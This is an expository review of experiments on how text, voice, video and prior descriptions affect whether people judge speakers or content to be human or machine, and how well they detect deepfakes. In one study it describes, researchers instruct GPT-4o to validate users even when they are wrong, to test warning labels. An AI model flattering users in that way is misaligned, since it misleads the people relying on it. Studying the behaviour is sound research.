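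## From text to speech: when a voice exposes a machine and when it humanises one

In Turing's imitation game, a voice would have revealed which player was the man. A voice can also reveal a machine through flat intonation or stress on the wrong word, faults that text hides. But text also hides the signs of thought and feeling that people hear in a human voice, so it can make a real person seem more mechanical. Experiments have found both effects.

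### Nine voice systems on tape

The best evidence that speech exposes machines comes from *Human or Machine?*, in which Li, Gao and colleagues tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which take spoken input and answer aloud. Three were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other six came from Chinese developers. Twenty-eight volunteers talked to the systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese. Every system received the same set of opening lines, such as "Mom, I only scored 60 in my math exam", and in most dialogues a facilitator first told the system what role to play.

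Listeners heard these dialogues in an online game, mixed with conversations between two people. Each recording lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and the listener had to say whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. In all, 397 people made 2,968 judgments.

| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 70% |
| Speech-to-speech systems (eight per language) | 7% to 31% | 10% to 23% |
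| Synthesised reading of a script | 26% and 38% (two programs) | 37% (one program) |

The English figures probably rest on very few judgments. Across both languages, listeners judged human speakers to be human about 70% of the time, almost exactly the Chinese rate, so English recordings must have made up only a small share of the total. The systems' highest and lowest rates, 31% and 7%, both come from English. The Chinese rates are more reliable and give a d′ from about 1.3 for GPT-4o to 1.8 for the weakest system. Even GPT-4o was therefore about as easy to tell from a person in Chinese speech as ELIZA was in Jones and Bergen's 2024 text test.

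Li and colleagues also edited the recordings in ways that mostly favoured the machines. They removed dialogues in which a system revealed what it was, and they evened out the volume and the pauses between turns. They discarded many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because many of the systems could not yet interrupt. Listeners would probably have identified these systems as machines more often in an unedited telephone call, especially if they could ask questions.

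### What gave the systems away

To find out why the systems failed, the researchers had 36 graduate students in AI rate the dialogues on 18 qualities, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). The systems came close to people in remembering what had been said, making logical sense and pronouncing words correctly. They did much worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, and they seldom hedged, said "um" or breathed audibly. Their words conveyed less emotion than people's, and their tone of voice even less.

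Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of them, by about two points on average. The changes may have corrected careless ratings, but the experts' knowledge may also have biased the machines' scores.

Some of the faults were in the wording and would have shown up in a transcript too. The systems agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and they spoke in formal, written-style sentences. When one person mentioned a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, for example, the system replied, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

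The synthesised readings help separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. Two text-to-speech programs read scripts in cloned voices of the studio volunteers. Some scripts were lightly edited human conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others. Listeners judged the readings human more often than they did most of the live systems, but far less often than real people, so a good script was not enough to make these voices convincing.

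Li and colleagues conclude that the live systems must have further weaknesses, such as failing to speak in a way that suits their role. That is plausible, but the readings also used different voice software, and both speakers in a reading were synthetic, while the first speaker in the other recordings was always a real person. The published rates combine the two kinds of script, so we can't tell how often a synthetic voice would pass if it read only words that people had spoken.

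### How much of the gap is due to the voice?

Comparing these results with GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in five-minute text games does not show that speech is much harder for machines. Li and colleagues did not test their systems in text, and the two experiments used different models, formats and prompts.

Researchers have tested GPT-4o in both text and speech, which allows a closer comparison. Without a persona, it won 21% of its text games against people, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. Results from the transcript readers in Rathi and colleagues' second study give the same figure. In speech, its d′ was about 1.3 in Chinese, which is within sampling error of the text figure, and 1.8 in English, where the sample was small. When GPT-4o had an informal persona, however, readers judged it human more often than they judged people human.

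The instructions in the speech test were closer to the ones without a persona. At most, they gave the system a role, such as a taxi driver or a friend back from Europe, and asked it to sound more human, without describing the character's manner in detail. Prompting may therefore explain much of the apparent gap between speech and text. Playing the recordings to some judges and giving others transcripts of the same dialogues would test this directly. Li and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could do this without making new recordings.

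### Hearing words or reading them

In 2016, the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley published four experiments that compared the two media directly. Some participants heard a speech, while others read the same words, and both groups judged whether a human or a computer had created them. The voice was a person's, for instance that of an actor reading a script. Participants who heard the speech were more likely to say that a human had created it, whether the real author was a person or a computer.

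Schroeder and Epley attribute this to *paralinguistic cues*, the features of speech other than the words, such as pace and intonation. When they removed the natural variation in these cues, hearing the words no longer had a humanising effect. Participants who watched a silent, subtitled video of a person performing the script were also no more likely to infer a human author than those who only read it.

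Text can make both people and machines seem less human than speech would. A person's written message lacks the vocal cues that would have made judges more likely to think a human wrote it. A computer's script lacks them too, when the alternative is a person reading it aloud. Because the voice led judges to answer "human" more often for both kinds of author, it seems to have changed their response bias more than their sensitivity to the difference between them.

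The participants had to judge whether a person or a computer had written the words, and the voice was poor evidence for that because an actor can read a computer's words as naturally as a person's. Li and colleagues' listeners judged whether the speaker was a machine, and the sound of the voice was direct evidence for that. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because an actor supplied the human vocal cues in one, while the machine had to produce them itself in the other.

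### Voices that pass for human

Some synthetic voices can now sound realistic, at least for a sentence. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played British listeners single sentences read by 40 people and by synthetic voices from ElevenLabs. The synthetic voices were either generic or clones, which copied a particular person's voice from about four minutes of recordings. Each experiment had 50 listeners.

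| Voices in the experiment | People judged human | Generic voices judged human | Clones judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and generic voices | 81% | 41% | – |
| People and clones | 62% | – | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Listeners could barely distinguish the clones from people, with a d′ of about 0.1 in both experiments that used clones. They could recognise the generic voices much better. (For the experiment with all three, the paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for people against generic voices, which the rates in the table can't produce. They imply about 0.9.)

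The share of human recordings that listeners judged human fell from 81% to 62% when clones replaced the generic voices, even though the human recordings stayed the same. How often real people are judged human in such a test therefore depends partly on how good the machines are, and a human voice is probably weaker evidence of a human speaker than it was in 2016, when few listeners would have suspected a natural-sounding voice of being synthetic.

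The task suited the clones because every recording was of a prepared sentence, and Lavan and colleagues cut breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones. It did not test whether a clone could hesitate at the right moment, stress the right word in answer to a question or react suitably to bad news. The speech-to-speech systems had to do all of this, and Li and colleagues' raters found them weakest at it. The clones were also made with different software from those systems, so comparing the studies can't show how much easier it is to read a sentence than to hold a conversation.

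Calm genres may favour synthetic voices for a similar reason. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, found that participants readily mistook unlabelled AI voices for human ones. The researchers suggest that a calm synthetic voice fits the exercise. An even delivery is normal in a guided meditation, though it would sound odd from a mother hearing about a failed exam.

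### More suspicion or less skill?

Larger tests on recorded clips suggest people can still recognise many synthetic voices, though less well than before. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. Players heard one clip at a time, said whether it was real or fake, and then learned the answer. The fakes came from 138 voice systems, compared with 13 in a 2021 version of the game.

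Players recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as in 2021 (73%), but only 64% of the real recordings, down from 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech but have grown more suspicious of real speech.

Their figures suggest that players also became less able to tell real clips from fakes. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake and so caught more of the fakes. At the 2021 level of sensitivity, players who accepted just 64% of real clips should have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. The most likely reason is that the fakes improved, since players caught only 61% of those from commercial systems, but the two games also used different real recordings and probably different players.

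In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners the openings of scam telephone calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Two synthetic voices and two men recruited online read the same scripts, which had "uh", "um" and short pauses written into them. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. The paper describes this as a d′ near zero, but half the clips were human, so an accuracy of 37.5% implies a d′ of about −0.6 or lower, which means the listeners heard differences between the voices but misread them.

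Listeners said they relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotional expression, which may help explain the result, since the researchers had built all three into the synthetic clips. The two human speakers may have been at a disadvantage, because it is hard to read a scripted "um" naturally. With so few speakers, one awkward reader could have greatly affected the result, so the study doesn't show that synthetic callers generally sound more human than real ones.

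### Which cues the channel removes

These experiments suggest that a text channel helps a machine when it removes cues the machine would get wrong, as with a system that writes sensible replies but speaks in a flat voice. Text hurts the machine when it removes cues the machine could have supplied, as with a script that an actor or a good voice clone could have read aloud. When a clone reads a prepared sentence, judges can hear almost nothing in the voice that distinguishes it from a person's.

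Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2025) tested part of this account in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether voice or text agents are more persuasive, and Voorveld and colleagues suspected that the quality of the synthetic speech was one reason. They found that a voice agent seemed more humanlike when its stress and intonation matched the information in the sentence, for example by emphasising what was new. Users also found this agent more personal and had a better opinion of the brand. A 2022 review, *Understanding the Design Elements Affecting User Acceptance of Intelligent Agents*, reports that people generally see voice interfaces as more humanlike than text ones, but that researchers have not established when this holds.

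The balance will shift as voice systems improve. All the systems in Li and colleagues' test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer *full-duplex* systems can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the telephone. According to *DuplexGen* (2026), several benchmarks now measure how quickly such systems respond and how well they handle overlapping speech and interruptions. These are largely the cues that Li and colleagues edited out, so an unedited live call would help or hurt a system depending on how well it handles them.

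### Adding a face

Video adds more cues that a machine has to get right. *Avatar V* (2026), from the developers of a program that generates videos of people talking, describes a test in which annotators saw a generated clip beside the real recording and tried to pick the real one. They were right 77.8% of the time, so the generated clip had a win rate of 22%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1.

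The developers also report that at least one of three annotators chose the generated clip in 61% of cases, and they take this as a sign of strong realism. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each annotator independently made mistakes 22% of the time, at least one of the three would be wrong in about 53% of cases. If all three were guessing, the figure would be 88%. The annotators could also compare the clip with the genuine recording, which someone receiving a video call could not do.

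In conversation, a face can impress people who know they are talking to an AI. *Talking surveys* (2026) compared a photorealistic talking avatar with a text interviewer that used the same language model. Most participants praised the avatar as natural, and one wrote, "I feel like I'm talking with a human." Others found its replies generic or repetitive, and the text interviewer drew similar complaints. For these participants at least, the avatar's face and voice did not hide weaknesses in what the model said.

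A face may also be a drawback. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated emotional support agents from 0 to 10. Voice-only agents scored 7.5 for trust and 8.15 for effectiveness, while agents with a virtual human body scored 7.05 and 7.2. These are simple averages of widely varying ratings, so the differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the body helped.

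### Humanlike and competent

Hearing people speak can raise judgments of their competence as well as their humanlikeness. In Schroeder and Epley's *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), evaluators, some of them professional recruiters, rated job candidates as more intelligent and competent when they heard the candidates' pitches than when they read them. Text had hidden some of the human speakers' strengths, or at least the signs by which people recognise them.

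A voice doesn't necessarily make a machine seem more competent. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), participants gave broadly similar evaluations whether an AI interviewed them by voice or by text. The researchers caution that the two versions also differed in their language model and interface, so the comparison could have missed a real effect of voice.

A voice can also sound less human without seeming less trustworthy. In Lavan and colleagues' first experiment, generic synthetic voices sounded much less real than human voices, yet listeners rated them slightly more trustworthy (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). Listeners gave these ratings before they were told that some of the voices were synthetic.

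*What's the Difference?* (2026) is the best test of whether a humanlike voice changes what people do. Participants diagnosed medical symptoms with the help of an AI that had either a humanlike or a machine-like voice. They rated the voices differently on seven of eight qualities, from a list that included humanlikeness, warmth and competence, but the AI influenced their diagnoses about equally with either voice. It shifted their confidence by about one point on the study's scale, and the difference between the voices was 0.05 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.24), so a large effect of the voice on confidence is unlikely. Because both groups heard the AI speak, the experiment can't show whether they would have relied on it less if they had read the same advice.

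## What judges are told before they meet the system

Describing a machine to judges changes what they expect of it without changing its output, whereas giving it a voice changes what they perceive. A label such as "written by AI" can distort a judgment by shaping how people read everything that follows. If two groups rate identical output under different descriptions, any systematic difference between their ratings must come from the description. The description's effect is harder to isolate in live conversations, because people with different expectations may also type different things and so get different replies.

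### Assimilation and contrast

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how expectations affect ratings. According to *assimilation* theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so a flattering description raises the rating. According to *contrast* theory, people react to the difference between what they expected and what they got, so a flattering description lowers the rating by setting a higher standard, and a modest one raises it.

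Assimilation should be strongest when the evidence is limited or ambiguous and the judge has to fill in the gaps. Contrast requires enough clear evidence for the judge to notice that the machine is better or worse than its description.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the two theories against each other before chatbots based on large language models were in common use. They told participants that a travel-booking bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or gave them no comparison. Separate raters had judged the toddler and the teenager low in competence and the executive and the professional high.

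The researchers hired customer-support workers to play the bot, because they wanted results that would still apply as AI improved. The workers did not know which description a participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 participants who suspected the bot was human, which left 140 for the analysis.

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Low-competence descriptions | High-competence descriptions |
|---|---|---|
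| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The order reversed after the chat, when people who had expected a toddler or a teenager rated the bot more highly than those who had expected an executive or a professional. The difference in willingness to keep using it was about 0.7 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.1).

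Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, and suggest that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent. The effect seems milder in their data, because the bot beat expectations on average even under the high-competence descriptions. The usability rating rose after the chat by about half a point under those descriptions and by 1.6 points under the low-competence ones.

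Some of the difference may come from how people used the scale, since a 4 can mean "good for a toddler". But this doesn't explain their willingness to keep using the bot very well, because a booking service is no more useful to a traveller for being good by a toddler's standards.

A follow-up with 20 people per description suggests that the description has to be very modest to help. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler but only 3.55 when it was described as a "young student", close to the 3.35 for a trained professional. Modest descriptions also made people less interested in trying the bot. Among 80 other people who read a description but never used the bot, interest in trying it averaged 1.5 for the low-competence descriptions and 2.95 for the high-competence ones.

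Warmth worked differently from competence. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot whose description suggested warmth (4.23 against 3.85), which fits assimilation. But the description made little difference to how warm they rated the bot after the chat, so the support for assimilation is only partial.

### A chatbot with caring or manipulative motives

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment that Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model from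 OpenAI, and the other half to a version of ELIZA.

Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The group told that it was caring also rated its mental health advice higher, as assimilation predicts. Contrast would have predicted lower ratings, since few chatbots of that time could meet an expectation of genuine care.

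The descriptions affected ratings of GPT-3 more than ratings of ELIZA. This also fits assimilation, because judges can read a fluent but impersonal reply as either concern or manipulation, while a nonsensical reply is hard to read as either.

People who thought the chatbot was caring also wrote more positively, the chatbot's replies became more positive in turn, and the difference between their chats and other people's grew as the conversation went on. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect a better conversation instead of a kinder reading of the same one. The study randomly assigned the descriptions but not the beliefs, so the causation could also run the other way. People whose chats went well had more reason to believe that the chatbot cared.

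### Companions, tools and warning labels

Newer experiments have used larger samples and language models that the participants already knew about. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed each of three groups a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

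The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups, and ratings of humanlikeness from 2.15 to 2.62. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. But they did not come to think that language models have bodily sensations such as tiredness.

People who saw the companion video trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77). A description can make a machine seem more humanlike without making it seem more reliable. The tool video may have had an advantage because it focused on tasks that language models do well. In a second study nine months later, with 604 people, the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. The machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

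Telling people about one of a system's abilities does not necessarily improve their opinion of its others. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. The longer list made the assistant seem more versatile but had no other reliable effect on the six judgments they measured.

Participants in these two experiments mostly judged machines they had not talked to. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. The only difference between the groups was a banner above the chat:

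- no banner
- a statement that the chatbot is AI, not human
- a warning that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure, presumably because most participants already knew this. The warnings lowered ratings slightly. Trust in the chatbot's morals fell by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in its performance and its perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11. These are assimilation effects in the negative direction, and they are far smaller than those in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, which had less than one-fifteenth as many participants per group.

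The researchers conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Participants who had read a warning were about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as those who had not. The evidence for this distinction is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and the 95% intervals include reductions of up to 0.2, which would be as large as any of the effects on trust. A small protective effect is therefore possible, though a large one is unlikely.

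### The same text under a human or an AI label

The simplest thing judges can be told is whether a human or an AI wrote the text. If people expect little of machines, an AI label should lower a text's rating under assimilation, in which ratings move toward expectations. Under contrast, the label should raise the rating of a good text, because the machine has done better than expected.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some read that the author was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some read that it was Claude, and some saw no author. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 without a label. No difference was significant, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The 95% interval for the human label's advantage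 over the AI label runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points.

The label did have a large effect on how long people thought the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was about 148 minutes for J. Taylor and about 6 for Claude, though people rated the text much the same under both labels.

Other research also suggests that labels affect how people judge the author more than how they judge the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises a study in which readers trusted a text equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but thought less of the qualifications and effort of creators who had. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI.

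Labels matter more when judges rate something the author is supposed to feel. For *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) collected 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled them regardless of who had written them. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect at the strict 1% level the researchers used. They excluded almost a third of the original participants, who could not recall what they had read about the author.

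The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time the human label raised ratings of quality from 3.60 to 3.91 out of 5 (d = 0.26, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations) and ratings of emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41 (d = 0.21).

Festor and colleagues present this as limited evidence of a bias against AI, but the two experiments agree more than that suggests. In the first experiment, too, the AI label lowered average quality ratings, from 4.13 to 3.91 for GPT-4's advice and from 3.64 to 3.52 for people's advice. Unlabelled advice scored nearly as well as advice with a human label, so the difference came mostly from the AI label lowering ratings rather than the human label raising them.

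The penalty was also smaller than GPT-4's advantage, so even with truthful labels, people in the first experiment preferred its advice (3.91) to human advice (3.64). *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which labels had a larger effect. AI replies were better than human replies at making people feel heard, but they lost this advantage when both were truthfully labeled.

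A lower rating under an AI label isn't always a mistake. To measure emotional empathy, Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations to the friend's. Someone who believes that software cannot have been through a break-up has good reason to answer no, however sympathetic the text. That belief does not justify a lower rating for quality, because the advice is equally useful whoever wrote it.

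### When readers supply the label themselves

In *A moral Turing test*, the 230 participants were not told whether a person or a GPT-3.5 model had written each justification. They guessed the source and said whether they agreed with the text. They agreed less with text they believed was from an AI, by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations depending on the kind of choice. The paper calls this an anti-AI bias.

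Readers may have disagreed with a justification because they believed a machine wrote it, but they may also have decided that a machine wrote it because they found it cold or foolish. Festor and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by assigning labels at random. They found smaller effects, although they also used different texts and questions.

In the study's hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, readers agreed more with the AI's justifications than with the human ones, even though they agreed less with the ones they attributed to an AI. They evidently credited people with many of the AI's better answers. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* avoided this confusion by having people rate moral passages before telling them that a computer had written some of them.

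The surrounding texts can also make a label matter more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A mixture gives people a reason to look for differences. Most experiments in which judges try to tell humans from machines use such a mixture, so they may produce a stronger reaction to suspected AI than people would have in other settings.

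### Whether the effect fades with contact

Descriptions should lose influence as judges see more of the system, but only for qualities they can observe by using it. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, people could see whether the bot found suitable flights, and a single chat overturned the advantage of the high-competence descriptions. The description still mattered afterwards as a standard to compare the bot against. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment, users could not observe the chatbot's motives, and the groups' judgments moved further apart over half an hour of conversation because each user's expectations affected the replies.

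Repeated use alone also changes how people rate a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every condition found a chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, over successive sessions. Researchers who compared first impressions under one description with later ratings under another could easily mistake this rise for an effect of the description.

None of these experiments randomly varied both the description and the amount of contact. Researchers could run one that does, and also show transcripts of the conversations to new readers who had seen no description. They could then check whether these readers also preferred the chats of people who expected a caring machine, which would show whether the description had improved the conversations themselves or only the users' opinions of them.

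## Detecting deception with more or less to examine: fabricated speeches and hidden objectives

Judges sometimes have to decide whether something is what it appears to be, such as whether a president really gave the speech in a video or whether a language model has a hidden objective. A narrow channel can make them more confident than they should be that the speech is authentic or the model is sound, regardless of how humanlike either seems. Researchers have studied both problems while varying how much people could examine.

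### Political speeches in seven formats

Few Turing tests present the same material in more than one medium, so their results rarely show what effect the medium had. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Half were genuine, and half were *deepfakes*, recordings that AI has altered or generated to show something that never happened. To make each deepfake, the researchers wrote a script, had a voice actor read it, and used software to match the president's lips in a real video to the new words.

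Each speech came in seven versions: a transcript, an audio clip, a silent video and a video with sound, plus subtitled versions of the last three. A computer randomly chose which version a participant received, so differences in accuracy between versions should come from the medium, not from the choice of speeches or people.

In the first experiment, 501 participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each one whether it was real. A later experiment with 1,006 people used more polished fakes, in which a text-to-speech program trained on the presidents' voices replaced the actors. These participants weren't told how many speeches were fake and got no feedback until the end.

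| Version of the speech | Correct, actor's voice | Correct, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | – |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People who read a transcript did little better than chance in either experiment. Video with sound helped most with the fakes. In the later experiment, when a fifth of the speeches were fake, watching the video instead of reading the transcript raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points on fabricated speeches and 12 on real ones. Transcript readers were therefore more likely than viewers to believe the fakes and less likely to believe the real speeches.

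Groh and colleagues also ran the first experiment on a public website, where 41,313 visitors took part. Visitors were right 83% of the time with the full video but only 43% with transcripts. With so many people, a score below 50% can't be due to chance, so something in the wording of these particular speeches must have misled them.

### What people relied on

Groh and colleagues conclude that people relied more on how a speech was delivered than on what was said. Adding subtitles to a silent video raised accuracy by only 5 points in the first experiment, and adding them to a video with sound made no real difference.

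The choice of speeches may have made the content less useful than usual. Half matched the public's idea of the president's views and half went against it, so participants probably gained little by asking whether he would say such a thing. The choice of speakers made the sound more useful, because most participants would have known both voices well and could compare an actor's impression with the original. When a synthetic voice replaced the actor, accuracy from audio alone fell from 81% to 65%. The lack of feedback may explain part of this fall, but in another experiment, where nobody got feedback, participants still caught more of the fake videos with an actor's voice (83%) than of those with a synthetic one (72%).

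A fuller channel can also make people too trusting. In a fourth experiment, all the footage was genuine, but in half the clips an actor had re-recorded the president's words. People who only listened caught the actor about 85% of the time and accepted the real voice 76% of the time. People who also saw the footage caught the actor about 75% of the time and accepted the real voice 84% of the time. Both groups were about equally able to tell the voices apart (d′ of about 1.7), but the video made people more likely to believe whichever voice they heard.

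All of these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech, then checked whether they mentioned suspecting that it was fabricated.

| Version | Suspicion about fakes | Suspicion about real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7% | 5% |
| Audio | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 32% | 6% |

Video still helped people who weren't told to look for fakes, but they wrote down no doubts about two-thirds of the fake videos. If half of all speeches were fake, a transcript that aroused no suspicion would be genuine 51% of the time, and a video 58% of the time. Even with video, then, noticing nothing wrong is weak evidence that a speech is genuine, although some participants may have had doubts they didn't write down.

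### The same scandal as video, audio and text

People who can detect more fakes in video might still believe a video as readily as an article when they come across it in the news. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, and placed it in an imitation Facebook newsfeed. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the survey included 5,724 people, and the scandal deceived 42% of participants when presented as a video, 44% as audio and 42% as text.

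*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on homemade deepfakes with 443 people. The videos created false memories of invented scandals, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

These findings conflict with Groh and colleagues' less than they seem to. Barari and colleagues used a single scandal to compare the media, and deepfakes vary so much in how easy they are to detect that a comparison using one story depends heavily on the choice of story. In their second experiment, only 21% of participants correctly identified a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, while 89% identified one of Trump announcing his resignation. Attention may matter too. In the experiment that didn't mention fakes, Groh and colleagues made people spend at least 30 seconds on each speech, probably longer than most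 people spend on a newsfeed post.

Viewers' politics also affected what they believed. Even with a fuller channel, people were reluctant to believe something damaging about their own side. When Barari and colleagues showed participants genuine leaked footage of Barack Obama talking to the Russian president, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed it was real. Groh and colleagues' participants mistook the same clip for a fake more often than any other real video.

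### Newer voices and videos

Fakes have improved since these experiments. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and played 300 listeners single clips, about five seconds long on average. Listeners correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones (d′ of about 0.7), and were more accurate with longer clips. When a separate group heard a real voice and its clone one after the other, they said about 80% of the time that both belonged to the same person. Unlike Groh and colleagues' participants, these listeners had no prior knowledge of the speakers.

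In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers silent five-second video clips of people speaking. The fakes came from seven recent video generators and two older deepfake collections.

| Collection | Fakes detected | Real clips accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generators | 53% | 76% | 0.8 |
| CelebDF++ | 75% | 76% | 1.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 70% | 73% | 1.1 |

These volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so a perfect fake would also have a detection rate of about 24%. The 53% should be compared with that figure, not with 50%, as the researchers do when they describe it as barely above chance. People could still recognise many of the new fakes, though fewer than in the older collections.

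Detection rates also varied widely between generators. Volunteers detected 77% of the clips from one commercial system, Grok Imagine, but only 25% of those that the open model LTX 2.3 had produced from the first frame of a real video. They mistook real clips for fakes at almost the same rate as this 25%, so they could not distinguish the LTX clips from real footage, at least without sound and in five seconds.

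The LTX clips nevertheless contained evidence of their origin. Given an LTX clip and a real one, each of the three best automatic detectors would rank the fake as more suspicious about 80% to 84% of the time. Players of Müller and Choong's listening game also missed evidence in the voices, since they classified 69% of the recordings correctly while an automatic detector classified 94.5% correctly. But such detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar generators. Several that did well on CelebDF++ were close to chance on the new videos as a whole.

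Having less to go on can make people more suspicious. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested how well 31 hearing people and 49 deaf or hard-of-hearing people, including cochlear implant users, could tell authentic recordings from fakes. The hearing participants judged 88% of the recordings correctly, and the others 76%. Most of the difference arose because deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rejected more authentic recordings, accepting only 70% of them. For these participants, reduced access to sound seems to have lowered confidence in genuine recordings more than it raised belief in fakes.

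### Lies told by real people

Software alters or generates the sound or picture in a deepfake, and this leaves traces. When a person lies, the voice and face are real and only the statement is false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. In a typical study, each person judged 16 statements, each lasting about 52 seconds.

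On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, with a d′ of 0.24. They recognised 61% of the truths but just under 48% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

Fifty of the studies tested more than one medium. Judges did worst with silent video, scoring 0.44 standard deviations lower than with video and sound, 0.37 lower than with sound alone and 0.28 lower than with a transcript. The other three media did not differ significantly from one another. Across the whole literature, accuracy ranged only from 50.5% with silent video to 54% with video and sound.

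Groh and colleagues' participants gained 29 points in accuracy by watching a speech instead of reading it. An extra medium may help only when the deception leaves evidence in it, which would explain the difference between the two sets of results. Hearing a speech helps a judge notice that an actor or a program is imitating a president's voice, but it helps much less when a stranger is speaking in their real voice, because honest people can sound nervous and liars can sound calm.

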